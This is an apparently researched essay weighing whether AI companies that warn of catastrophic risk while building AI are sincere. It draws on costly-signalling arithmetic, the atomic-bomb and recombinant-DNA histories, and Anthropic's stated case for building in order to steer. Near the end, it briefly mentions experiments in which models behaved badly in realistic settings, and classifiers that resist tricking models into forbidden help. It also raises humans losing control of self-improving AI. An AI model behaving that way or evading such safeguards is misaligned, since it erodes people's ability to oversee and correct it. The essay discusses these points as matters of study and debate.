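# Warning about AI risk while building AI: sincerity, self-interest and the case for steering rather than abstaining

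## The argument, the accusation and how to test them

Several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also warn that it could do catastrophic harm. They warn that people could use AI for weapons or cyberattacks, that it could cause economic upheaval, and that humans could lose control of it. Their most serious warnings are about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. These companies build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and are among the firms spending the most to make the next ones more capable.

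Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, is the clearest case. On 19 November 2026 it raised $81 billion in its initial public offering, the largest on record, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* (2026). The money will help pay for about $900 billion in commitments for computing power and data centres. In its filing for the offering, the company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026). On the day of the offering, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of both "very real risks" and a rare opportunity to shape the technology for the better, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026).

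Other AI companies also warn about the technology they build. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, both sharpened their warnings about AI systems that design and train their own successors. That same month, both announced preliminary applications to list on the stock market. An AFP report in The Star, *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), covered both developments. By November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was also warning that people might lose control of self-improving AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026). Many people find it hard to believe a company that warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions to speed the technology up. Critics hear "hypocrisy or fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

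A developer who thinks the danger is real can steer or abstain. Steering means building the technology in order to influence how people develop, use and regulate it. Abstaining means refusing to build it, or quitting the work, because of the harm one expects. The companies say they are steering.

### The case for warning and building

Anthropic summarizes the case in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character it wants its models to have. It calls its position "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. The argument needs four premises.

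1. AI will have very large effects, some of them good and some of them terrible.
2. Developers see the dangers earlier than other people do, and so owe them a warning.
3. Someone will build the technology whether or not any particular developer does.
4. A careful developer among the leaders makes the outcome better than it would otherwise be.

A developer who accepts all four should warn and should also build. But the first two premises support only the warning. A scientist who accepts them could issue it from a university, or resign from a company and issue it then. The factual half of premise 2 is fairly solid: Axios notes that the large laboratories work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and with early training data on later models months ahead. So they have something to report. (Outsiders also have no easy way of checking the report, which will matter below.)

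The third premise is the replaceability argument, the claim that abstaining changes little because someone else would build the same thing. The argument requires rivals to replace a developer who drops out quickly, because even a temporary delay in building powerful AI may be very valuable. In an essay of September 2026, which Moran quotes, Amodei wrote that slowing down by even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and using the time for safety work, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. On that view, a withdrawal that delayed the whole field by a year would be valuable, so the argument holds only if rivals would close the gap much faster than that. The argument also has a circularity, because each company can truthfully point to the others, yet the companies together make the premise true. This is presumably why those who accept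 it so often call for coordination.

Premise 4 holds only if the benefits of a careful developer joining the race outweigh the harms. Such a developer can do safety research on the strongest models, get a hearing from governments, and push rivals to copy its practices, which Anthropic calls a race to the top. It also adds another competitor, with its own investors and talented staff, to a race that it considers too fast. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for stopping the race, are certain that the benefits do not outweigh the harms. They say in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status and raise investment?*, a page on the book's website, that they told Sam Altman and Elon Musk before the two men co-founded OpenAI that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger.

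Premises 3 and 4 are also in slight tension. If a rival would do the same work in the same way, it makes no difference whether a developer takes part or abstains. Its presence matters much only if whoever would have taken its place is considerably worse. The argument for steering therefore depends on a developer's judgement of its own competitors' character.

### The accusations

Critics make four main charges against the companies that warn.

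The most common charge is that the warnings are advertising, because they imply that the product is powerful enough to end civilisation and so worth buying and investing in. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication, makes this charge in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), and Richard Seymour makes a harsher version in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). The second charge is that the warnings are meant to bring about regulatory capture, in which rules are shaped to serve an established firm, for example by burdening its smaller competitors. The Star reported that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" for this purpose.

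Other critics, such as Lennard (2026) in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argue that the choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons. The last accusation is that talk of safety gives moral cover to conduct that the speakers themselves describe as dangerous. According to Hindustan Times, an open letter published in the week of Anthropic's share sale called the company's course a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good". A member of the AI safety community makes a related complaint in *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*. The member recalls that the community's leading figures steered engineers to Anthropic and that allied billionaires invested in it because the founders promised to put safety first, and says that the company then turned towards commercial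 and military customers.

People often combine these charges, though they don't fit together very well. Capture works only if governments take the warnings seriously and legislate. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, presents distraction as a way to fend off regulation. On this account, cigarette companies did it by sowing doubt about harm, and AI companies do it by flooding the debate with harms that have yet to happen. A company might want one kind of law and fear another, but a critic who claims this has to say which laws. Critics who allege moral cover take the danger seriously and complain that the companies do not. These differences are useful because charges that imply different conduct can be checked against what the companies did.

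### Three questions that people run together

The debate raises three questions: whether the speaker believes the warning, whether the warning is true, and, if it is true, whether building is justified. Answering one leaves the other two largely open, and people hold most combinations of answers.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He thinks they are right about the danger but should not be building AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend), publicly agreed with him about the danger but kept his job. Yudkowsky and Soares think some AI chief executives are two-faced but that the danger is real. Andrew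 Ng, a computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, rejects the warning. In October 2026 he called extinction talk "a ridiculous statement for any business to make" and compared AI to aviation, which engineers made safe by finding and fixing one fault after another, according to NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026).

Ng's remarks mix the question of why people warn about AI with the question of whether they are right. He lists three motives for exaggeration (publicity, fundraising, and rules against freely available models) and also says that technology "just doesn't work that way". Only the last claim bears on whether the warning is true. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that whether talk of danger is profitable has no effect on whether the danger exists, and that one has to study the technology to find out. They also point out that researchers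 with no company to promote were warning years before the present companies existed. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By their account, he left that threat out when he addressed Congress in 2023 and listed privacy, disinformation and other nearer-term worries instead. If the fear were only a sales pitch, one would expect him to voice it more as his company had more to sell.

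Motive matters only when people have to rely on testimony. Anyone can assess a published experiment or an argument without trusting the person who produced it. But when the evidence is an unreleased model, the public has only the company's word, and it is reasonable to give that word less weight if the company gains by it. This applies to reassurances as much as to warnings, since a company also has an interest in saying its unreleased model is safe.

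People often profit from warnings they believe. Someone who sells storm shutters gains from hurricane warnings, and probably has shutters on his own house. Coxon insisted that the fear at Anthropic was "not a marketing stunt", and Serazio replied that a warning can be alarmist and an advertisement at once, whether or not anyone intends it. Both can be right, because Coxon was describing what people at the company think, while Serazio was describing how their statements affect customers and investors. A warning is sincere if the speaker believes it, even if the speaker also profits from it or is wrong.

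Incentives can also shape what people believe, without anyone lying. This happens partly through selection. People who think AI is harmless have little reason to join a company organised around its dangers, and people who think nobody should build it stay away or leave. Those who remain will mostly believe both that the danger is grave and that they ought to be building AI, even if none of them has changed their mind. People also persuade themselves of things that it benefits them to believe. Each of Anthropic's seven founders holds a fortune of more than $20 billion, according to Hindustan Times. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company, which weakens the financial motive, but each would still have several billion dollars, as well as influence and standing.

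This pressure gives a founder a strong reason to believe that his own company makes human extinction less likely, which is premise 4, but no obvious reason to believe that AI risks causing it in the first place. So even good evidence that a company's leaders are frightened gives us rather little reason to think they have judged their own role correctly.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists have tools for analyzing sincerity. The basic difficulty, according to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2021), is that a person cannot credibly report what only she knows when others know she has a reason to misrepresent it. Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker gives up nothing to make, so someone who does not believe it can make it just as easily. Two people who want the same thing can still inform each other perfectly well this way, but cheap talk becomes less informative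 as their interests diverge.

A costly signal is an act that would require a large sacrifice from someone who did not hold the belief it expresses, so it is evidence of that belief. According to Game Theory 101's *How can highly resolved actors convince others about how much they care about an issue?*, those who care less about an issue will not make the sacrifice. Making it therefore distinguishes those who care more. Even a billion-dollar cost is not evidence of belief if believers and pretenders would both willingly bear it.

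CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies four kinds of costly signal to AI:

- tying hands, where the price falls due if the speaker breaks a public commitment, for instance a commitment to test its models;
- sunk costs, where the speaker pays at the start, for instance by building testing facilities;
- installment costs, where payment continues into the future, as with lasting arrangements to verify what a system does;
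- reducible costs, where the speaker pays at the start and can recover the money later depending on how it behaves, as with investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

Amodei's statement on the day of the listing belongs to the first kind. He said Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and "will not bend to either business or political pressure", as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* (2026). The promise had little downside for Anthropic that day. It would hurt the company only if the company broke it, outsiders could tell, and they punished the company for it. The promise contains no date or measurable threshold, so outsiders would probably struggle to tell whether it had been broken.

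Promises to act only if competitors do the same are even weaker evidence. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a worldwide system for suspending frontier development, provided that no competitor used the pause to get ahead, and The Star noted that few people expect that condition to be met soon. A company that sincerely accepts premise 3 would make this offer, but so would one that wanted credit for making it and expected never to have to follow through.

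In an invented example, 100 of 200 AI companies sincerely believe that their technology is dangerous. An observer who picks a company at random should put the probability that it is sincere at 50%. Of the sincere companies, 90% issue a public warning, and 60% of the others do so too because warnings bring publicity. Of the 150 companies that warn, 90 are therefore sincere, so an observer who hears a warning from the chosen company should raise the probability to 60%.

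Suppose these companies can then do something costly, such as turning down a large contract on safety grounds. Half of the sincere companies that warned do it (45), but only a tenth of the insincere ones that warned do (6). A company that both warned and took the costly step is therefore sincere with probability 45 out of 51, or about 88%.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem in the form that uses odds:

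odds of sincerity afterwards = odds before × (chance that a sincere company does it ÷ chance that an insincere company does it)

The warning multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, and the costly act multiplies them by 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5. Even odds therefore become 1.5 to 1 after the warning and 7.5 to 1 after both.

Suppose next that refusing the contract has a hidden benefit. It attracts customers and recruits, so 60% of the sincere companies and 40% of the insincere ones now refuse. The multiplier falls from 5 to 1.5, which makes refusing no better as evidence of sincerity than the warning was.

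| What the observer sees (invented figures) | Sincere companies that do it | Insincere companies that do it | Multiplier | Probability of sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | – | 50% |
| A warning | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| A warning, then a costly act | 50% | 10% | 5 | 88% |
| A warning, then the same act with a hidden benefit | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 69% |
| A warning, then no costly act when the chance came | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 45% |

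An observer who thinks the benefit is as likely to exist as not should average the two sets of figures, which gives about 77%. In the bottom row, a company that warns and then passes up the chance to make a sacrifice ends slightly below where it began, even though half of the sincere companies in the example do the same. A company also can't climb the table by repeating its warning. The companies that issue a tenth warning are much the same as those that issued the first nine, so the tenth has a multiplier close to 1.

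In real cases, people have to estimate these percentages themselves, and those who dislike a company will choose different ones from those who admire it. The method is useful mainly because it makes them state where they differ. It also tests only sincerity. The 88% is the probability that the company believes its warning, and a company can make large sacrifices for a mistaken belief.

Sincerity also may not last. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Patell and Guest study how the United States might persuade other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and two of the obstacles they describe seem to apply to companies too. The first is what they call a type shift. The usual models assume that the sender's character stays fixed, but new people take over and existing ones change their aims. A company that acquires public shareholders is an obvious candidate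 for such a shift. They call the second obstacle a power shift. A sacrifice that looks large today may be trivial compared with what the same actor could gain once its technology is much stronger, so an insincere actor might make the sacrifice and wait.

### What to ask of each case

This raises five questions that apply equally to companies that play down the danger and companies that warn about it.

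1. What did the speaker warn of? Hubinger's estimate, a chance of more than 10% that AI kills all humans within a decade, commits him to something. "Profound risks" commits nobody to anything.
2. What did the speaker ask for? It might be a law that binds the speaker too, a law that falls mainly on smaller rivals, more money, or nothing at all.
3. Who gained and who paid? Contracts and share prices count here, and so do recruits, reputation and access to governments, since these are where a hidden benefit would most likely lie.
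4. Did conduct match the warning, especially at moments when matching it was expensive?
5. What would the rival explanation have predicted?

Critics and defenders most often skip the fifth. If warnings are advertising, we should expect them to cluster around product launches and fundraising, and to fade when they start to frighten customers. If the aim is regulatory capture, the company should back rules that hurt smaller firms and resist rules that hurt itself. A company using its warnings as a distraction should have little to say about present harms, and one using them as moral cover should drop its commitments when they begin to cost money.

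The 2024 essay *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?* argues that if extinction talk were a strategy of the technology industry, most of the industry's leaders would have engaged in it. The warnings came instead from the heads of specialised AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, while most chief executives of the technology giants dismissed the risk or played it down. The essay concludes that the warnings were probably genuine. This pattern is some evidence of sincerity, but a defender of the advertising theory could fairly reply that a young company seeking investors gains more from sounding momentous than an established one with a reputation to protect. The pattern has also weakened since Wang, Meta's head of AI, issued a warning. His warning would be expected if the danger had become harder to deny, but also if rivals had noticed that warnings do a company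 no harm.

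## Atomic scientists and geneticists who faced the same choice

Physicists in the 1930s and 1940s, and geneticists in the 1970s, warned about technologies they were creating themselves. They had no company shares to sell, so their motives are less of a distraction and it is easier to see whether steering worked.

### The failed pact and the letter to Roosevelt

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany for London, conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron struck a nucleus and made it emit two neutrons, those could strike two more nuclei, and so on, releasing an enormous amount of energy. He feared the consequences from the start. He patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and urged colleagues to share dangerous results only among themselves. According to the historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, Britain's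 leading physicists thought the chain reaction was unworkable, as it was in the form Szilard then proposed, and found secrecy alien to science. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

In January 1939 physicists learned that neutrons could split uranium nuclei, a process called fission, and the danger became much more plausible. Szilard, by then in New York, tried to get laboratories outside the dictatorships to share their manuscripts privately and delay publication. Scientists would still send papers to journals to establish who had found what first, but the journals would hold off printing them. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard first proposed secrecy. He later deferred to the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia group's papers. Two prominent British physicists promised support,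 a group in Washington agreed, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

That left Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris, the only other team then doing the key experiment, and he refused to withhold its results. Weart reports that he disliked secrecy in principle and thought private copies would leak anyway. He also found it hard to believe that every laboratory would honour a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. And if others published first, his group might lose the funding it needed to develop industrial nuclear power. AI companies now give similar reasons for not stopping alone.

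The secrecy pact failed because Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused to join it. In April 1939 the group published a measurement showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later Germany held a secret meeting on fission and started a military project, according to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). Katja Grace's case study of Szilard, summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), concludes that the publication prompted several powers to begin weapons programmes.

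Szilard then turned to steering. He persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939, warning that Germany might be working on a bomb, as Physics World's *Leo Szilard* recounts. The letter probably had little practical effect, though the story of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, usually starts with it. Ord says that the programme then spent three years under a badly run committee with few resources. He traces the acceleration to a British report and to Mark Oliphant, a physicist who flew over to find out why the Americans had not responded to it. The United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three. Grace also doubts that Roosevelt's committee caused the acceleration.

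Szilard's fear of a German bomb was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered fission, but Germany turned out to be a weak competitor. Park, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment*, reconstructed the reactor that German physicists tested in April 1945. To sustain a chain reaction, it would have needed about twice as much uranium and 2.2 times as much heavy water as it had, more than Germany's entire estimated stock. German graphite, the alternative to heavy water, was too impure. Without a reactor, Germany could not make plutonium. The other route to a bomb was to separate out the rare isotope uranium-235, which for the Americans required the largest industrial project anyone had yet undertaken. Yet from 1939 to 1942, the Americans thought Germany was ahead.

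### Rotblat's exit

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the bomb project because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. He wrote in his 1985 article *Leaving the bomb project* that he had never envisaged using the Allied bomb, even against Germany (quoted in Miller, *leaving manhatten project*, 2005).

Rotblat worked at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico, and gives his reasons for leaving in another extract from the same article, reprinted as *Rotblat Account*. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, remarked at dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat felt this betrayed an ally whose soldiers were dying by the thousand every day. In conversations over the morning news, Bohr told him that he feared an arms race between East and West. Towards the end of 1944, Rotblat learned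 that Germany had abandoned its project, and he asked to go home. In an interview quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he had doubted from early on whether his presence was justified, but had stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut.

The authorities made it difficult for Rotblat to leave. Intelligence officers produced a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that parts of it were fabricated, and the head of intelligence conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The agreed story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. According to Holdren in *Retrospective*, he was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

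According to Rotblat, many of his colleagues had also joined mainly because of Germany. Once that reason disappeared, their most common reason for staying was to see whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral qualms in the first place and were content to let others decide. Rotblat was recalling, forty years later, people who had made the opposite choice, so his account of their motives may be a little unkind, though the number who left is not in dispute.

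There is no sign that his departure slowed the bomb. It could not work as a warning either, because a costly signal has to be visible and he had to hide his reason for leaving. His colleagues thought he was only going home to look for his wife.

Rotblat had more effect later. He moved into medical physics, helped found Britain's Atomic Scientists Association, and organised a travelling exhibition on nuclear energy called the Atom Train. His work with the philosopher Bertrand Russell led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists met to discuss nuclear dangers, and in 1995 he and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize. It is hard to say how much of this depended on his leaving the Manhattan Project. Scientists who stayed until the end of the war also campaigned afterwards, and some of them joined him at Pugwash. Leaving probably gave him moral authority, but most of his influence came from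 fifty years of organising. He was not sure he had learned enough to act differently if a similar situation arose.

### The Franck Report and the petition

Most of the scientists who objected to using the bomb stayed on the project and tried to influence the decision from inside. In June 1945 a committee at its Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, sent the government a secret report. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that other nations could overcome the American head start in three or four years and draw level in eight to ten, and that neither secrecy nor control of uranium ore would prevent this. The committee asked the government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning, and to demonstrate it first in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations.

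The committee's case against surprise use applied whether or not countries could agree to control nuclear weapons. If they could, a surprise attack would destroy the trust that an agreement required. If they could not, an arms race would begin once the bomb was revealed, and the United States should delay revealing it to lengthen its lead. In that case, even a demonstration might be a mistake. The committee also addressed the objection that Congress and the public would want a return on the money already spent. It replied that Americans had accepted large stocks of poison gas that their army did not use.

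Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, falsely told him that Stimson was away, and Franck left it with an assistant, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Nobody knows whether Stimson read it. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, had attached a note objecting that the committee had ignored the lives that using the bomb would probably save. He added that if the bomb was not used, the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would bring. A government committee had already recommended dropping the bomb without warning, and its scientific panel (Compton, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer) saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

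Szilard tried again with a petition. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), was dated 17 July and signed by 70 people in Chicago. Unlike the Franck Report, it did not call for a demonstration. It asked the president not to use atomic bombs in the war unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. In a covering letter to an earlier version, Szilard told colleagues that people condemned Germans for their silence under the Nazis, and that the project's scientists would have far less excuse for staying silent.

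The petition never reached the president. The same museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how Groves insisted that it go through official channels, received it that way, and kept it until August, when Stimson's assistant filed it as secret. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller out of collecting signatures by telling him that scientists had no business meddling in politics, even though Oppenheimer had just advised the government to use the bomb. Groves also looked without success for evidence he could use to punish Szilard. Less famous signers had less protection, and few worked on weapons again, some because they could not get security clearance and others because they did not want to.

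Working on the bomb gave the scientists early knowledge of the danger and a chance to put detailed proposals to officials, but almost no influence over how the government used it. The four scientists with a formal advisory role recommended using it. Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis conclude from this history that people can reliably affect such decisions only if they make them. Langosco (2022), reviewing their study in *Linkpost*, accepts only a weaker version, that people who want influence need a good understanding of the institutions they work in. The weaker version seems about right for Szilard, who treated the decision as open when officials had largely made it.

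Having been insiders helped the scientists more after the war. The Franck committee became the core of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and former project scientists promoted an American plan to put dangerous nuclear work under an international agency. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on such an agency, and an arms race followed, as the committee had predicted.

### The geneticists' pause

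The biologists asked for less at first and had much more success. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was developing recombinant DNA, made by joining genetic material from different organisms. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that tumour genes from one of Berg's viruses might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain the work was safe, so he suspended it. By the summer of 1973 other researchers had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and the genes functioned there.

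In July 1974 eleven scientists, including leading figures in recombinant DNA research, published a letter in *Science* titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked researchers everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of such work, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They conceded that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that the pause would hold back worthwhile science. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists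 protested, but everyone observed the pause.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, with several lawyers and 16 journalists present. They concluded, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume under safeguards matched to its estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment:

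- minimal, with ordinary precautions such as laboratory coats and no food;
- low, with restricted access and safety cabinets for work that might release droplets;
- moderate, with gloves, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards, and microbes that survive poorly outside the laboratory;
- high, with air locks, showers on leaving, treated waste, and microbes that scientists had rigorously tested to confirm they could not spread.

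The idea of using weakened microbes was one of the meeting's main achievements because it allowed for human error. Some experiments remained off limits, including copying genes from highly dangerous pathogens and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products.

The NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976. They set four physical levels, P1 to P4, and three biological ones, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, for example, scientists had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory; at EK3 they also had to feed the bacteria to animals to check. The NIH could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules. It relaxed them over the following years as researchers found the dangers to be minimal. Berg later suggested that the early caution had helped the field succeed, partly by calming the public. (The National Library of Medicine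 is itself part of the NIH, so its favourable account of the guidelines is not quite an outsider's.)

The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* notes that the broader lessons of Asilomar remain controversial. One criticism is that scientists kept the decision among themselves. The meeting proposed in the 1974 letter was for "involved scientists", and the people who would do the experiments wrote the first rules for them. Another criticism is that they left out the hardest questions, such as military use. The summary statement deals with accidents, and containment measures such as air locks would not stop a government from deliberately releasing an organism.

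Defenders can reply that journalists watched the whole meeting and that a public agency wrote the binding rules. Legislators were free to overrule the scientists, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted for its own moratorium in 1976. If the meeting had also covered weapons, it might have agreed on nothing in its four days. That seems a fair defence of one conference's agenda, but it is a weaker defence of the years that followed, when the same people could have raised the omitted questions elsewhere.

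Several of the geneticists who signed the warning were deferring their own most promising experiments, which is evidence that the warning was sincere. It turned out to be mostly wrong about the danger.

### What carries over to AI companies

Ord cautions against treating the atomic bomb as a guide to later technologies, and lists differences such as the absence of total war and the larger role of companies.

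| Condition | Atomic bomb | Recombinant DNA | Private AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled deployment | The US president and the military | Laboratories, under the rules of their funder | Each company's leaders, within limits set by investors and governments |
| Who could do the work | Two groups for the key experiment of 1939; later, five major powers tried to build a bomb | A growing number of laboratories, mostly with NIH money | Several competing companies |
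| Whether others could observe a pause | Yes for publications, no for secret weapons work | Largely, through publications and grants | Yes for released models, much less for training |
| Money at stake | About $1.8 billion of public money in the last three years | Research grants; no practical application yet | Hundreds of billions of dollars, much of it from private investors |

The chief executive of an AI company can refuse to release what the company has built, a power Szilard lacked. This favours founding a company over joining someone else's project, and it means the failure of the Franck Report does not show that steering must fail. But only those who control the company have this power. An employee who writes a worried memorandum is in much the same position as Franck, and no chief executive controls what rivals release.

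Rotblat's experience applies more directly. He joined for a reason that could stop being true, and he noticed when it did. The claim that someone else will build AI anyway has no obvious point at which it would stop being true, because there will nearly always be another competitor. A company that relies on it should therefore say in advance what would change its mind, such as a verified agreement among its rivals or evidence that they are much further behind than it thought. Otherwise its staff are likely to do what most of Rotblat's colleagues did and find a new reason to continue.

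An AI pause would resemble Szilard's 1939 pact more than the 1974 moratorium. The geneticists gave up months of work in a field with no products, and a single funder, the NIH, could later enforce the rules. AI companies have Joliot-Curie's worries about rivals and funding on a far larger scale, and they have no equivalent of the NIH, so governments would have to enforce a pause. The companies could still copy the precision of the 1974 letter, in which the geneticists specified which experiments should stop, who should assess the danger, and when scientists should meet to decide what came next.

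The method that followed Asilomar is harder to apply to AI. The geneticists began with strict containment and loosened it as evidence came in, which is sensible when a mistake would be small enough to learn from. This would work for many of the harms that AI companies warn about, such as misuse in cyberattacks. For an irreversible loss of control, however, the evidence would have to come from somewhere other than the accident.

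## Anthropic's founding and the case for building in order to steer

In 2021 a group of researchers left OpenAI after a dispute with its executives and founded Anthropic, saying they wanted to put safety first. Several of them had helped start the AI race that worried them. In 2019, while at OpenAI, they worked out scaling laws, which show that a model improves predictably as developers make it larger and train it on more data. Partly because of those results, they led the training of GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. Anthropic recounts this work in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), its essay explaining why the company exists.

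### What Anthropic argued in 2023 and in 2026

In the 2023 essay, Anthropic expected AI to matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, possibly within a decade, and warned that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably. It compared the difficulty to chess, where a grandmaster can easily spot a novice's bad moves but not the other way around, and said people may soon be in the novice's position. It also expected rapid progress to disrupt jobs and the balance of power, and to push competitors into using systems they could not trust. It granted that this picture might be wrong and that working on AI might have biased its judgment.

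Anthropic did not claim to know how hard the safety problem was. It described three possibilities and gave itself a different job in each:

- If safety is easy, existing techniques are nearly enough, and the company's work mostly brings the benefits of AI sooner.
- If safety is hard but solvable, the company finds safe ways to train powerful systems and spreads them.
- If safety is essentially unsolvable, the company gathers the evidence and sounds the alarm, so that the world can prevent anyone from building such systems.

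The last job is a strange one for a company that sells AI, because doing it well would end the business. Anthropic also warned that an unsolvable problem might look easy until very powerful systems existed, and said it should assume it might be in that situation until it had good evidence otherwise. So Anthropic has the greatest need to notice evidence that the problem is unsolvable, but it would also lose the most by announcing it.

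Anthropic's emphasis had changed by 2026. In 2023 it called the need to do safety research on frontier models "a major reason" for its existence. In the constitution it published for Claude on 21 January 2026, it made its case for building AI in one sentence, based on the replaceability argument. It also described commercial success as central to its mission because sales pay for frontier research and give the company more influence over policy and industry norms.

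Five days later Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple and that authoritarian countries would carry on if companies in democracies stopped. In the interview *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he has also said that even modest proposals face opposition backed by trillions of dollars of capital. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the January essay's remedies more valuable than its warnings. By September Amodei was arguing for delay. He can consistently think a delay is both valuable and hard to arrange, but "untenable" was a strong word for something he recommended within eight months.

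Anthropic's case depends on four ways a careful company might reduce risk by building AI: doing research, influencing rivals, influencing governments, and taking a place that a less careful company would otherwise have. Each rests on different assumptions, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Safety research that needs frontier models

Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in models close to human ability, in which case nobody can study it in small ones. Some safety methods also work only on large models. Anthropic gives the example of Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow a written set of principles. Researchers also need to know whether methods that work on today's models will work on bigger ones. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will have to come from large models. A company that builds them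 guarantees its researchers access, and other developers can use the findings.

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and joined Anthropic about six months before recording 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* in July 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president and raises the conflict of interest himself. The results he lists in the interview include Constitutional Classifiers, which make it much harder to trick a model into giving forbidden help, and experiments by Anthropic and others in which models behaved badly in fairly realistic settings. Anthropic has also published its research on what happens inside models so that others can use it, as Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*.

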